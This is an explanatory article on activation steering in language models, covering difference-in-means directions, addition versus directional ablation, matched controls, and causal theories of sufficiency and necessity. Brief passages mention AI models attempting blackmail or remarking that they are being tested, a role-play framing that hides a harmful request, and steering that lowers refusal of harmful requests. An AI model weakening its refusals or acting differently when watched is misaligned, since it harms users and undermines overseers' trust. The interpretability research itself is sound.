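# Sufficiency and necessity evidence in activation steering

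## Two ways to edit a model's activations

Activation steering is a family of methods for changing a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. The model's weights, the parameters it learned in training, stay the same. Engineers use steering to control models, and researchers also use it to study them. If an edit at one place makes a model refuse a request, attempt blackmail or remark that someone is testing it, the edited activations presumably have something to do with that behaviour. It is harder to tell how much they contribute, and the answer depends partly on whether the edit adds something to the model's internal state or removes something from it.

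### Activations, the residual stream and directions

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. Braun (2025) describes the usual steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. The model looks up a vector, which is a long list of numbers, for each token. It passes these vectors through a stack of layers that mix in information from the surrounding text, then converts the final vector into a probability for every token that could come next. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta whose weights anyone can download, has 80 layers, and each activation has 8,192 numbers.

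Models of this type are transformers, and a transformer layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes a correction and adds it. In the simplified form that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives:

next activation = current activation + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token alone. The running total is called the residual stream. Each layer takes this total as its input, so an edit at one layer can affect everything after it. Later layers also add to the total, so they can put back what a researcher has removed.

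An activation with 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector of length one. Steering assumes that some features of a text or a behaviour correspond to directions, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more of the feature is present. Braun separates a weak version of this idea (some features work this way) from a strong one (all or nearly all do), and judges the strong version almost certainly false. Steering needs only the weak version, as long as the feature being steered is one of those that correspond to a direction.

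The usual way to find a direction is to subtract one average from another. *Selective Steering* (2026) calls this difference-in-means approach the most established one.

 The researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in the behaviour of interest; for refusal, these could be requests that the model declines and requests that it answers. The researcher runs the model on both sets, records the activation at the same layer and token position each time, averages within each set and subtracts:

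v = (mean activation with the behaviour) − (mean activation without it)

Averaging cancels much of the variation from prompt to prompt and keeps the systematic differences between the sets, including unintended ones. If the refused requests also happen to be longer or to mention weapons more often, v will partly encode length or weapons.

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested Llama 3.3 on 100 requests with a slightly off premise, such as drafting a message that is a little unkind. The model answered 42 of them with a clarifying question, which the study calls a derail. Jalal-Kamali took the activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written anything. The direction was the mean activation for the derails minus the mean for the other responses, computed on half of the prompts and tested on the other half.

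*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition with a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" minus "Hate". Adding a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90% in the small model GPT-2-XL. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues developed a wider set of techniques called representation engineering. In 2024, Rimsky and colleagues averaged over many pairs of examples instead of using one, and Arditi and colleagues introduced directional ablation in work on refusal.

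### Addition and ablation with numbers

Suppose activations have only two numbers. If the mean is (4, 6) over refused requests and (1, 2) over answered requests, the difference is v = (3, 4). This vector has length 5, and dividing by 5 gives the unit direction r = (0.6, 0.8).

Now take one activation, h = (2, 1). Its component along r, meaning how far it reaches in that direction, is the dot product h·r = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Activation addition computes

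h' = h + αv

where α sets the strength and the sign of the push. With α = 1 the result is (5, 5), whose component along r is 7. Directional ablation computes

h' = h − (h·r)r

which here means subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The result is (0.8, −0.6), whose component along r is zero. Neither edit touches the part of h that is perpendicular to r.

Adding the direction with a negative α subtracts the same amount from every activation, regardless of how much of the direction was there, so it is not equivalent to removing the direction. The table shows both edits applied to h and to two other activations, with α = −1.

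| Activation | Component along r | After subtracting v | New component | After ablation | New component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | (−1, −3) | −3 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |
| (7, 1) | 5 | (4, −3) | 0 | (4, −3) | 0 |
| (5, 5) | 7 | (2, 1) | 2 | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 |

Negative steering and ablation give the same result only for (7, 1), whose component along r equals the amount subtracted. For (2, 1), negative steering subtracts too much and leaves a component of −3, which points opposite to r. Negative steering also preserves the differences between activations along r. Components of 2, 5 and 7 become −3, 0 and 2, so a later layer could still tell the three apart along r. Ablation removes those differences by setting all three components to 0.

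Ablation sets the component along r to zero, but the mean over answered requests, (1, 2), has a component of 2.2 along r. Ablation therefore moves even a typical answered request away from its usual position.

In Jalal-Kamali's experiment, the two edits affected behaviour differently. Llama derailed on 40% of the test prompts with no push, 0% with the strongest negative push and 86% with the strongest positive push. Ablating the direction reduced derails but didn't eliminate them. They fell from 21 of 50 to 9 of 50 on one half of the prompts and from 23 of 50 to 5 of 50 on the other. The 0% result doesn't show that removing the direction would stop every derail, because the negative push could easily carry activations well past zero along the direction. That push had a length of 12, and the median activation length at that layer was 12.1.

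Jalal-Kamali added the vector only at layer 40 but projected the direction out at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add it back. Ablating at every layer is common practice. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removes the direction at three points within every layer.

Values of α are not directly comparable across studies, because some researchers scale v to unit length and others don't, and because activations differ in length across layers and models. To account for this, Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, divides the length of the added vector by the average length of the activations at that layer. On that measure, Jalal-Kamali's strongest push is roughly 1.

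### Scoring the behaviour

One striking completion proves little, so researchers run the edited and unedited model on many prompts and compare rates. They then need a way to decide which outputs count. Turner and colleagues counted wedding-related words in some tests, used a trained classifier for positive and negative sentiment, and used another language model, GPT-3.5, to check whether a text was about a given topic. Jalal-Kamali used six language models to label each response against fixed written categories and took the most common label. Raj's main tests needed no judge because they used questions with two possible answers and measured the probability the model gave to the answer that matched the behaviour.

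Each choice has drawbacks. Two-answer questions are easy to run and score, but Raj found that effects measured on them carried over unevenly to free writing. Judges can label free writing, but they disagree. On the kind of prompt used in the derail experiment, Jalal-Kamali's judges reached an agreement score of only 0.533, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Still, labelling errors should affect edited and unedited runs about equally, unless the edit itself makes the text harder to classify, and a few disputed labels can't explain a drop from 40% to 0%.

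### Why a matched control is needed

A large enough edit in any direction will disturb a model, so a change in behaviour after an edit may be due to the edit's size rather than its direction. Researchers can check this by running a matched control, in which they repeat the edit with a random or unrelated direction and keep everything else equal.

Steering with a random direction can itself change the outcome. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.58 percentage points at one strength and by 7.81 at twice that strength. At the higher strength, the negative of the direction under study lowered the outcome by 24.88 points more than the random direction did. About a quarter of the total drop from the unsteered model could therefore be generic disturbance, which a comparison with the unsteered model alone would not have shown.

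A random direction is also a fairly weak control. Raj adds two stricter ones: a direction computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and a direction matched for how much it distorts the model's output on unrelated material. The learned directions outperformed all three kinds of control, but this does not always happen. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, compared task vectors, which are built from examples of a task, with other structured vectors of the same size. Llama responded selectively to the correct task vector, while Qwen, a model from Alibaba, responded to several of the vectors. Part of a task vector's effect may therefore come from features it shares with vectors built for other purposes.

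Matching the control is difficult for ablation. Jalal-Kamali ablated a random unit direction and found almost no change in derails (21 to 19 on one half of the prompts, 23 to 23 on the other), even though most of the completions changed in wording. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, however, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation. An activation of length 12.1 has a typical component of about 12.1/√8192, or 0.13, along such a direction, so the control removes very little. The result rules out the possibility that the ablation procedure itself suppresses derails, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen after removing an equally large but irrelevant part of the activation. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* uses a more demanding control by ablating a candidate direction that had failed an earlier validation test.

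### The comparison with brains

Neuroscientists have long run similar experiments. They stimulate a region and watch what the animal or patient does, which resembles addition, or they damage or silence it and look for what is lost, which resembles ablation. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explicitly compares ablations in neural networks to lesions. In both cases, researchers assume that a component takes part in producing a behaviour if removing or damaging it impairs that behaviour.

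A model is much easier to experiment on than a brain, for reasons listed in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). Researchers can record every unit in an artificial network, on any number of inputs and without recording noise, and can set any unit to any value. Different laboratories can study the same network, whereas no two brains are alike and neurons change over time. Researchers can also run the same input twice, once with the edit and once without. If the model always picks its most probable next token, as in Jalal-Kamali's experiment, any difference between the two outputs comes from the edit.

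However, a researcher can remove exactly 2 units along r without knowing everything that r represents, and making the edit more precise does not solve this problem. For example, Braun cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that steering a model towards positive sentiment also made it refuse fewer harmful requests.

They also do not settle what a successful edit proves. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) objects to the common inference that a direction is "the" mechanism because adding it produces the behaviour, since other pathways may be equally able to produce it. From ablation, people infer that the model needs a feature because removing it stops the behaviour. Zhao more carefully writes that ablation "suggests necessity on a distribution", meaning the range of prompts tested, and that steering "suggests sufficiency in a context". On other prompts, another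 feature might compensate for the one removed, and a direction added by hand may bypass the computation that would normally have produced it.

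## What "sufficient" and "necessary" mean as causal claims

Zhao's qualifiers, "in a context" and "on a distribution", depart from the logical use of "sufficient" and "necessary", which allows no exceptions. In logic, A is sufficient for B if B is true whenever A is true, and A is necessary for B if B is never true without A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives water and oxygen as necessary conditions for human life. Its example of a condition that is both necessary and sufficient is being born within the sound of the Bow Bells, which traditionally defines a Cockney.

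A single exception refutes either claim, so steering experiments hardly ever meet this standard. Jalal-Kamali's strongest push made Llama derail on 86% of the test prompts, so it was not strictly sufficient. The model still derailed on some prompts after ablation, so the direction was not strictly necessary either. Even a rate of 100% would not show that the push is sufficient by itself, because the push is a vector of 8,192 numbers that works only inside a running model with intact later layers, and only on prompts that a clarifying question could answer.

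### Mackie's short-circuit

Ordinary causes fail the logical test too. In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) imagines experts who conclude that a short-circuit caused a house fire, though they know it was neither necessary nor sufficient. An overturned oil stove could also have started a fire, and the short-circuit would not have started one without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right spot. However, the short-circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short-circuit.

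Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In symbols, the effect P occurs if and only if

(A and X) or Y

where A is the cause, X is whatever else A needs, and Y covers every other way of producing P.

For refusal, A could be a large component along the refusal direction. X would include later layers that respond to that component, and Y would cover any other route to a refusal. An addition experiment adds A on prompts where the model was not refusing. If the model now refuses, X must already have been in place. An ablation experiment removes A on prompts where the model was refusing. If the refusals stop, no other route was active on those prompts. If they continue, either another route was active or A was never part of the cause, and the experiment can't be used to determine which.

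Mackie suggests that "A caused P" often means, roughly, that A was necessary and sufficient in the circumstances. The circumstances depend on the question, which determines the group being compared. Mackie calls this group the causal field. The virus is a good answer to "What causes influenza?" if the question is what separates people who catch it from everyone else. It doesn't explain why only some of the people exposed to the virus fall ill, since all of them were exposed. Similarly, a direction computed from harmful and harmless requests may explain why a model treats the two groups differently without explaining why it refuses one harmful request and answers another.

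### The dispute in biology

Geneticists have used "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe experimental results for about 70 years, according to *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"* (Anderson and Sternberg, 2019). They call a gene necessary for a process if disabling the gene prevents the process, and sufficient if activating the gene makes the process occur in excess, or at a place or time it normally would not. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes neuroscientists using the two words in the same way.

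Yoshihara and Yoshihara objected in 2018 to the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In logic, the phrase works like a definition. Four equal sides and four equal angles are necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because every square has them and every polygon that has them is a square. Genes don't work this way, because a gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary if another gene can do the same job. According to a summary by the European Association of Science Editors, *The phrase "necessary and sufficient"* (2018), Yoshihara and Yoshihara proposed using "indispensable and inducing" instead in most cases.

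Anderson and Sternberg reply that biologists use "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand for the results of two experiments and don't intend it as a definition. Nobody who calls a gene sufficient thinks it would work in isolation. This is a fair defence among specialists, who know what the experiments were, but it is weaker when a result reaches other people, who may take the phrase to mean that researchers have found the whole cause.

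The reply also concedes that when researchers activate and then silence a whole population of neurons, some cells may be responsible for the first result and others for the second. Steering has the same problem, because a direction computed from two sets of prompts can mix several features. Adding the direction might produce refusals through one feature, while ablating it might stop refusals through another.

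Anderson and Sternberg also distinguish permissive factors from instructive ones. A car stops without petrol, but a full tank doesn't make it go faster than a half-full one, so petrol is permissive. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so removal alone doesn't distinguish them. Ablating a direction has the same limitation. A model might stop refusing because it has lost something that drives refusal, or because it can no longer identify what the request is about. Adding the direction at several strengths helps to separate these possibilities.

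### Pearl's three probabilities

Steering experiments produce rates, and Mackie's formula has no place for them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined three probabilities in 1999 that do, which *Estimating Probabilities of Causation with Machine Learning Models* (2025) reviews. Let X be 1 if the factor is present and 0 if it is absent, and let Y be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it doesn't. For any one case, Y₁ is the outcome with the factor forced to be present and Y₀ is the outcome with it forced to be absent. Then:

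Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1)

Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0)

Probability of necessity and sufficiency: PNS = P(Y₁ = 1 and Y₀ = 0)

Among cases where the factor and the behaviour both occurred, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which the behaviour would not have occurred without the factor. Among cases where neither occurred, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which adding the factor would have produced the behaviour. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all cases in which the behaviour would occur with the factor and would not occur without it.

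Here is an invented example. A researcher ablates a refusal direction on 100 harmful prompts and adds it on 100 harmless ones.

| Prompts | Edit | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful | Ablation | 95 | 10 |
| 100 harmless | Addition | 2 | 96 |

These totals don't show which prompts changed. Assume for now that no prompt flips the other way, which is an instance of what Pearl calls monotonicity. Ablation then never makes the model refuse a request that it had answered, and addition never makes it answer a request that it had refused. The 10 refusals left after ablation must all come from the original 95, so ablation stopped 85 of them:

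PN = 85/95 ≈ 0.89

On the harmless prompts, the 2 original refusals are still among the 96, so addition turned 94 of the 98 answers into refusals:

PS = 94/98 ≈ 0.96

Without the assumption, up to 5 of the refusals after ablation could be new, so PN could be as high as 90/95, or 0.95. Similarly, PS could be as high as 96/98, or 0.98. A researcher who has kept the result for each prompt can count the flips and doesn't need the assumption.

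The two figures don't combine into one. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) notes that PNS is a weighted sum of the other two probabilities:

PNS = P(X = 1, Y = 1) × PN + P(X = 0, Y = 0) × PS

This holds for one factor in one population. In the invented example, the two experiments use different prompts and give X different meanings. The unedited model is the case where the factor is present in the ablation experiment, but the case where it is absent in the addition experiment. Each experiment therefore has its own PNS, 0.85 for ablation on the harmful prompts and 0.94 for addition on the harmless ones. Averaging or multiplying these numbers would not give the share of prompts that pass both tests, because no prompt was used in both.

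To get a single figure, the researcher could apply the same two settings to every prompt. In the earlier example with two-number activations, the component along r was 7.2 for the mean refused request and 2.2 for the mean answered one. The researcher could set the component to each value in turn on all 200 prompts. The share of prompts that the model refuses at 7.2 and answers at 2.2 would be the PNS for those settings and that mix of prompts.

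*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, also tests each example for both necessity and sufficiency. It uses only the questions that a model answers correctly with the real image and incorrectly with a plain grey one, and reports the share of these that pass both tests.

Other researchers use the same words for different quantities. Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, define sufficiency as the probability of the effect given the cause, and necessity as one minus the probability of the effect given something other than the cause. For the invented harmful prompts, necessity on this definition is 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, almost the same as PN. But if a model refuses 20 of 100 prompts and ablation changes nothing, PN is zero, while necessity on their definition is 0.80 because refusals were rare to begin with. Adding their sufficiency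 and necessity and subtracting one corrects for this (0.20 + 0.80 − 1 = 0), and they show that the result equals an older measure of causal strength by the philosopher Ellery Eells.

*Beyond Sufficiency* (2026), which explains predictions made from time series, uses a different condition for the probability of sufficiency (PS). It counts only inputs where deleting the selected part of the input changes the prediction, and measures how often that part alone preserves the original prediction. A reported "probability of sufficiency" is therefore hard to interpret without its formula.

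### When there are two causes

The difference between sufficiency and necessity is clearest when a behaviour has two causes. Suppose either of two model components, A and B, can trigger a refusal, as in an OR gate. Each is then sufficient, but neither is necessary while the other is present. If refusal instead requires both components, as in an AND gate, each is necessary, but neither is sufficient while the other is missing.

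*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses these gates to explain activation patching, a method related to steering that copies an activation from one run of a model into another. For example, a model might complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". If the behaviour under study is the answer "Rome", the Colosseum prompt is clean and the Louvre prompt is corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying corrupted activations into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activations they replace are necessary to maintain it.

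| Arrangement | Copy clean A into the corrupted run | Copy corrupted A into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A OR B | Behaviour returns | Behaviour continues |
| A AND B | Behaviour stays absent | Behaviour stops |

Noising alone will miss both parts of an OR gate, and denoising alone will miss both parts of an AND gate. Adding a direction resembles denoising, and ablating it resembles noising. However, steering usually applies the same vector to every prompt, while patching copies a value from a particular prompt.

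*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score outputs during training, labels noising "necessity" and denoising "sufficiency". But it calls the effect of setting a component to zero a "component-removal effect", and warns that zeroing can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. Directional ablation also sets something to zero, so the label "necessity" would not apply to it either under this usage.

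Heimersheim and Nanda also give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the probability of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt replaces both words with random ones, noising shows that the two words, the head and the neuron are all necessary. Denoising shows that the neuron alone is sufficient, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps. Similarly, adding a direction late in a model could be sufficient for refusal even if several earlier steps are normally necessary for the model to refuse.

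The OR gate is an old problem in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) retells a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breaking doesn't depend on either rock individually, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination. In a network, two neurons could each push a third close to its maximum. Removing one of them would then change little, and a search that ablates one component at a time would miss both.

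It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination happens in language models. Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large one, and that components' effects usually add up, so each one is detectable. Researchers had already found a related case called self-repair, in which a backup component takes over only after the main one fails. For both cases, Mueller recommends ablating a component where it is active, injecting it where it is inactive, and counting it as a cause if either edit changes the behaviour.

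In Mackie's cricket example, an injured wicket-keeper cannot bat, and the substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune alone would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat. The injury was necessary because it caused both. A direction early in a model could play the same role if it feeds two later routes to refusal. Ablating it would stop the refusals, even though the model would still refuse if it lost only one of the routes.

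Mueller also warns that an effect may not depend on an earlier cause in a chain, even when each step depends on the one before. For example, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. In an invented parallel for refusal, a role-play framing hides what a harmful request is about but also raises the component along the refusal direction, so the model refuses anyway. Ablating the direction stops the refusal, and removing the framing lowers the component. But the refusal doesn't depend on the framing, because the model would have refused the plain request too.

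Dependence carries through a chain when the middle step is a bottleneck that every path passes through and the first step can fully control it. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream at a layer could be such a bottleneck, but a single direction usually isn't. So even after showing that a prompt feature changes a direction and that the direction changes refusal, a researcher still has to test whether the feature changes refusal.

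### Is necessity out of reach?

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains the levels using aspirin and headaches. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies them to refusal. The table adapts examples from both papers.

| Level | Aspirin | Refusal |
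|---|---|---|
| Seeing (association) | How often do headaches and aspirin go together? | Can an observer predict refusal from these activations? |
| Doing (intervention) | Will taking an aspirin now relieve the headache? | Does changing these activations change how often the model refuses? |
| Imagining (counterfactual) | Would the headache have gone without the aspirin? | The model answered this harmful prompt. Which change would have made it refuse? |

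Evidence from one level doesn't by itself answer a question from a higher one. Joshi and colleagues place patching and steering at the second level, because these experiments compare outputs with and without an edit, averaged over many prompts. If behaviour changes, the edit is sufficient to shift it. They place necessity claims at the third level, because these concern whether the output on a particular prompt would have been different had the component been absent.

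To answer a counterfactual question by Pearl's method, a researcher infers the background conditions behind the observed case (abduction), changes the factor of interest (action), and works out what follows with the background held fixed (prediction). Joshi and colleagues give the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have produced if its layer-5 activation had come from "The Colosseum is in". They argue that patching carries out only the action, and that the other two steps require a structural model, which specifies how the variables depend on one another and what stays fixed.

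This argument is strong for headaches because nobody knows everything about the patient that affected the outcome, and nobody can rerun the afternoon without the aspirin. By contrast, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes a network as a deterministic causal model whose only external variable is the input. For a fixed input and a fixed edit, every activation and output is fixed too. If the model picks its words at random, the random seed is another input that the researcher can fix. Nothing is then left to infer by abduction, and prediction only requires running the model again.

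The rerun also matches the formal definition of a counterfactual. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* describes a counterfactual as two worlds that share the same background noise, one with the intervention and one without. Running a model with and without the intervention, on the same prompt and with the same seed, creates such a pair. Mueller also says that counterfactuals are easy to obtain in neural networks. If a model refuses a prompt but answers it when a researcher ablates the direction and changes nothing else, the researcher has observed both outcomes and can say that the model would not have refused that prompt under that ablation.

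When a model samples tokens at random, the same random numbers can select different tokens depending on how the software uses them, so whether a particular refusal "would have happened anyway" may depend on the sampling method. Researchers can avoid this by having the model always pick its most probable token, or by running many seeds and comparing refusal rates.

So researchers can test necessity with respect to an edit. Testing a counterfactual about a high-level variable, such as whether the model would have refused if it had not judged the request to be harmful, is still difficult because no single number in the network is labeled "judged harmful". The test requires a hypothesis about the steps the model follows. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents such a hypothesis as a small causal graph of inputs, outputs and intermediate variables, any of which a researcher can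 set to a chosen value.

The researcher must then connect the graph to the network. Asiaee uses two translations, one from activations to high-level variables and one from changes in those variables to edits of the network. Both are part of the hypothesis, and either could be wrong. If the direction partly encodes the topic of weapons, ablating the direction may remove the judgement of harm, the topic or both. Rerunning the model a thousand times on those prompts won't show which it removed, because each rerun makes the same ambiguous edit. The philosopher James Woodward's definition of an intervention rules out part of this problem, because it requires that an intervention not affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the intended variable.

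Joshi and colleagues are therefore right that a successful edit doesn't identify "the" mechanism, since rerunning it would never rule out other mechanisms. But their case against necessity claims is too broad, unless they mean claims about high-level variables. They come close to this position themselves, since they treat when patching amounts to a true counterfactual as an open question and recommend using both noising and denoising as a practical step towards closing the gap.

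Joshi and colleagues examined 186 published claims from 50 papers and found that readers could take about half of them as stronger than the evidence allowed, which suggests that the distinction matters in practice. Language models did most of the classification, so the proportion is only a rough guide. Typical problems included saying that a model "encodes" a concept and calling a set of components "the circuit", although a rerun on the same prompt supports neither statement.

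### Dose, prompts and background

Even a claim about an edit holds only for the conditions that produced it. A push that is sufficient at one strength may be insufficient at a lower one. If it works only at strengths that ordinary prompts never produce, it shows that later layers can respond to the signal but not that they ever receive it. Necessity depends on what replaces the removed component. In the two-number example, a refusal might stop when the component is set to zero but continue when it is set to 2.2, the value for the mean answered request. Comolatti and Hoel point out that calculating necessity requires first specifying the alternatives to the cause.

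Both claims also depend on the prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts can find components that distinguish the two people. It can't find components that recognise a question about political leaders, because they do the same thing on both prompts, even though the model may need them to answer either one. A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests also misses anything that both sets share.

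The results of restoring or removing a component also depend on the background, meaning everything else going on in the model during the edit. Zhao warns that a value copied from a clean run may not fit the context of a corrupted one. That mismatch could explain a failure to restore the behaviour, and the failure would then be weak evidence that the component is insufficient in its usual surroundings. For removal, the neuroscience review *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* notes that a behaviour that survives without a brain area shows only that the area is dispensable under the conditions tested.

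Asiaee proposes that researchers state which inputs and which interventions a score averages over. In one example, a test swaps each internal variable between two runs with a certain probability. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the disturbance much more severe, so the score measures something different. A full statement of the invented ablation result would be: "On these 100 harmful requests, setting the component along r to zero at every layer, with the model always choosing its most probable token, stopped 85 of 95 refusals." The 85 might change if the researcher ablated at only one layer or set the component to 2.2, and finding out would require another run.

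## Interventionist accounts of cause and mechanism

When an edit stops 85 of 95 refusals, the edit caused the change, but the variable the researcher meant to edit may not have. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward gives conditions for telling the difference. On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or its probability. X and Y are variables, each with at least two possible values. For example, X could be the component of an activation along a direction, and Y could be whether the model refuses.

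The word "some" makes the test easy to pass, since one change to X in one set of circumstances is enough. Deciding what counts as an intervention is harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* shows why with a barometer. Air pressure affects both the barometer's reading and the weather, so the reading predicts storms without causing them. If someone sets the dial at random, the reading stops predicting storms. But if they set it to match the air pressure, the reading still predicts storms, and the dial looks like a cause.

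### Woodward's four conditions

Woodward's first condition is that the intervention alone fixes the value of X, so that the usual causes of X lose their influence. Addition fails this condition. In the earlier example with two-number activations, adding v turns components of 2, 5 and 7 into 7, 10 and 12, so the prompt still affects the result. Ablation passes, because it sets all three to zero. A researcher could also set every component to some other chosen value c:

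h' = h − (h·r)r + cr

Failing the first condition is a minor fault. Eberhardt and Scheines describe "soft" interventions, which add a new source of variation to X and leave the old ones in place. In one example, researchers give people random amounts of extra income. Wages still affect each person's total income, but because the extra amount is random, the experiment can show what more income does. Addition can likewise show that raising a component makes refusal more likely, but not what happens when the component is exactly 7, because different prompts end up at different values.

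The second condition rules out routes that bypass X. For example, giving patients a drug may speed their recovery because they expect it to, even if the drug itself does nothing. Whether a steering vector has this fault depends on what X stands for. If X is the component along r, adding a multiple of r changes nothing else in that activation. But if X is the model's judgement that a request is harmful, a direction that also encodes the topic could cause a refusal through the topic instead. An edit with this fault is called fat-handed. In an old example from John Locke, pounding an almond changes its colour but also its texture and taste, so it is a poor way to find out what the colour does.

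A large push along r also shrinks the rest of the activation, because Llama and most similar models rescale activations to a standard size before each layer's computations. Jalal-Kamali's strongest push was about as long as the median activation at that layer. If the two were at right angles, rescaling shrank the rest of the activation by about 29% in the next layer's input, since 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. This could change the model's behaviour whatever r represents. A random vector of the same length has nearly the same side effect, which is one reason to run a matched control.

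Under the third condition, nothing that causes the intervention may also affect Y by another route. The person who checks the air pressure before setting the dial violates this condition. Steering usually satisfies it, because the researcher chooses a vector and a strength in advance and uses them on every prompt. The condition fails if a classifier turns steering on only for requests that look harmful, since the harmful content then affects both the steering and the answer. The researcher can fix this by comparing each prompt's steered run with its unsteered run.

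Finally, the intervention must leave every other cause of Y unchanged, except for those on the path from X to Y. An edit to one activation meets this condition, at least if X is only the component. However, researchers often add a vector at every token or ablate a direction at every layer, and each of those activations is a separate cause of the output. A change in behaviour then shows that the direction matters somewhere in the model, but not that it matters at layer 40 or at the last token of the prompt.

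Moderate steering at one layer and one token is therefore a good soft intervention on a component. It is much more doubtful as an intervention on the concept the researcher named the direction after, and most published claims are about the concept.

### Causes that a single edit misses

An intervention that changes nothing doesn't prove that X plays no part. Suppose X affects Y directly and also through a later variable Z:

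Z = bX

Y = aX + cZ

If a component X directly increases refusal Y (a = 2) and also activates a later step Z (b = 1) that reduces refusal (c = −2), the total effect of X on Y is a + bc = 2 − 2 = 0. Woodward would call X a direct cause of Y but not a total cause. To find the direct effect, a researcher has to hold Z fixed while changing X.

Combining interventions can also reveal backup mechanisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a trait that depends on one group of genes, while a second group becomes active only if the first fails. Geneticists can keep the second group switched off and vary the first, then switch off the first and vary the second. In a language model, a researcher could ablate a direction while holding later components at the values they had in the unedited run. If the behaviour disappears only when those components are held fixed, the direction contributed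 to it and the later components were compensating for the ablation.

### Stability, specificity and grain

Many uninteresting factors pass Woodward's test for causation. For example, oxygen is a cause of every house fire. Woodward therefore also compares causes by their stability, their specificity and how well their level of detail fits the effect.

A stable relationship continues to hold when other things change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hooke's law, which says that a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it has been stretched. The law fails if the spring is stretched so far that it breaks, so it describes a real causal relationship over a limited range. A steering vector that produces refusals at moderate strengths and gibberish at high ones has a similarly limited range. Relationships also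 differ in how well they hold across background conditions. Smoking causes lung cancer in people with different diets and in different environments, but a vector tested on a hundred English requests may have a different effect in a long conversation or in another language.

Mckilliam (2024), in *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle*, explains specificity with a radio. Cutting the mains stops the music, but also the fridge and the lights. The radio's own switch affects only the radio but has just two settings, while the volume knob has many, each producing a predictable volume. A steering direction that makes a model refuse by disrupting everything the model does is like the mains. A direction is more like the knob if refusals rise steadily with steering strength while answers to unrelated questions stay the same.

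A cause's measured specificity depends on how often the cause takes each of its values, which steering studies rarely discuss. *Measuring causal specificity*, by Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues, uses information theory to show that specificity is not well defined until someone states those frequencies. Jalal-Kamali's derail rates, which were 0% with the strongest negative push, 40% with no push and 86% with the strongest positive push, illustrate this. If the three settings are equally common, knowing the setting gives about 0.46 bits of information about whether the model derails, where one bit would settle a yes-or-no question with even odds. If 90% of runs have no push and 5% have each of the others, the figure is about 0.07 bits, so the direction looks much less specific when strong pushes are rare.

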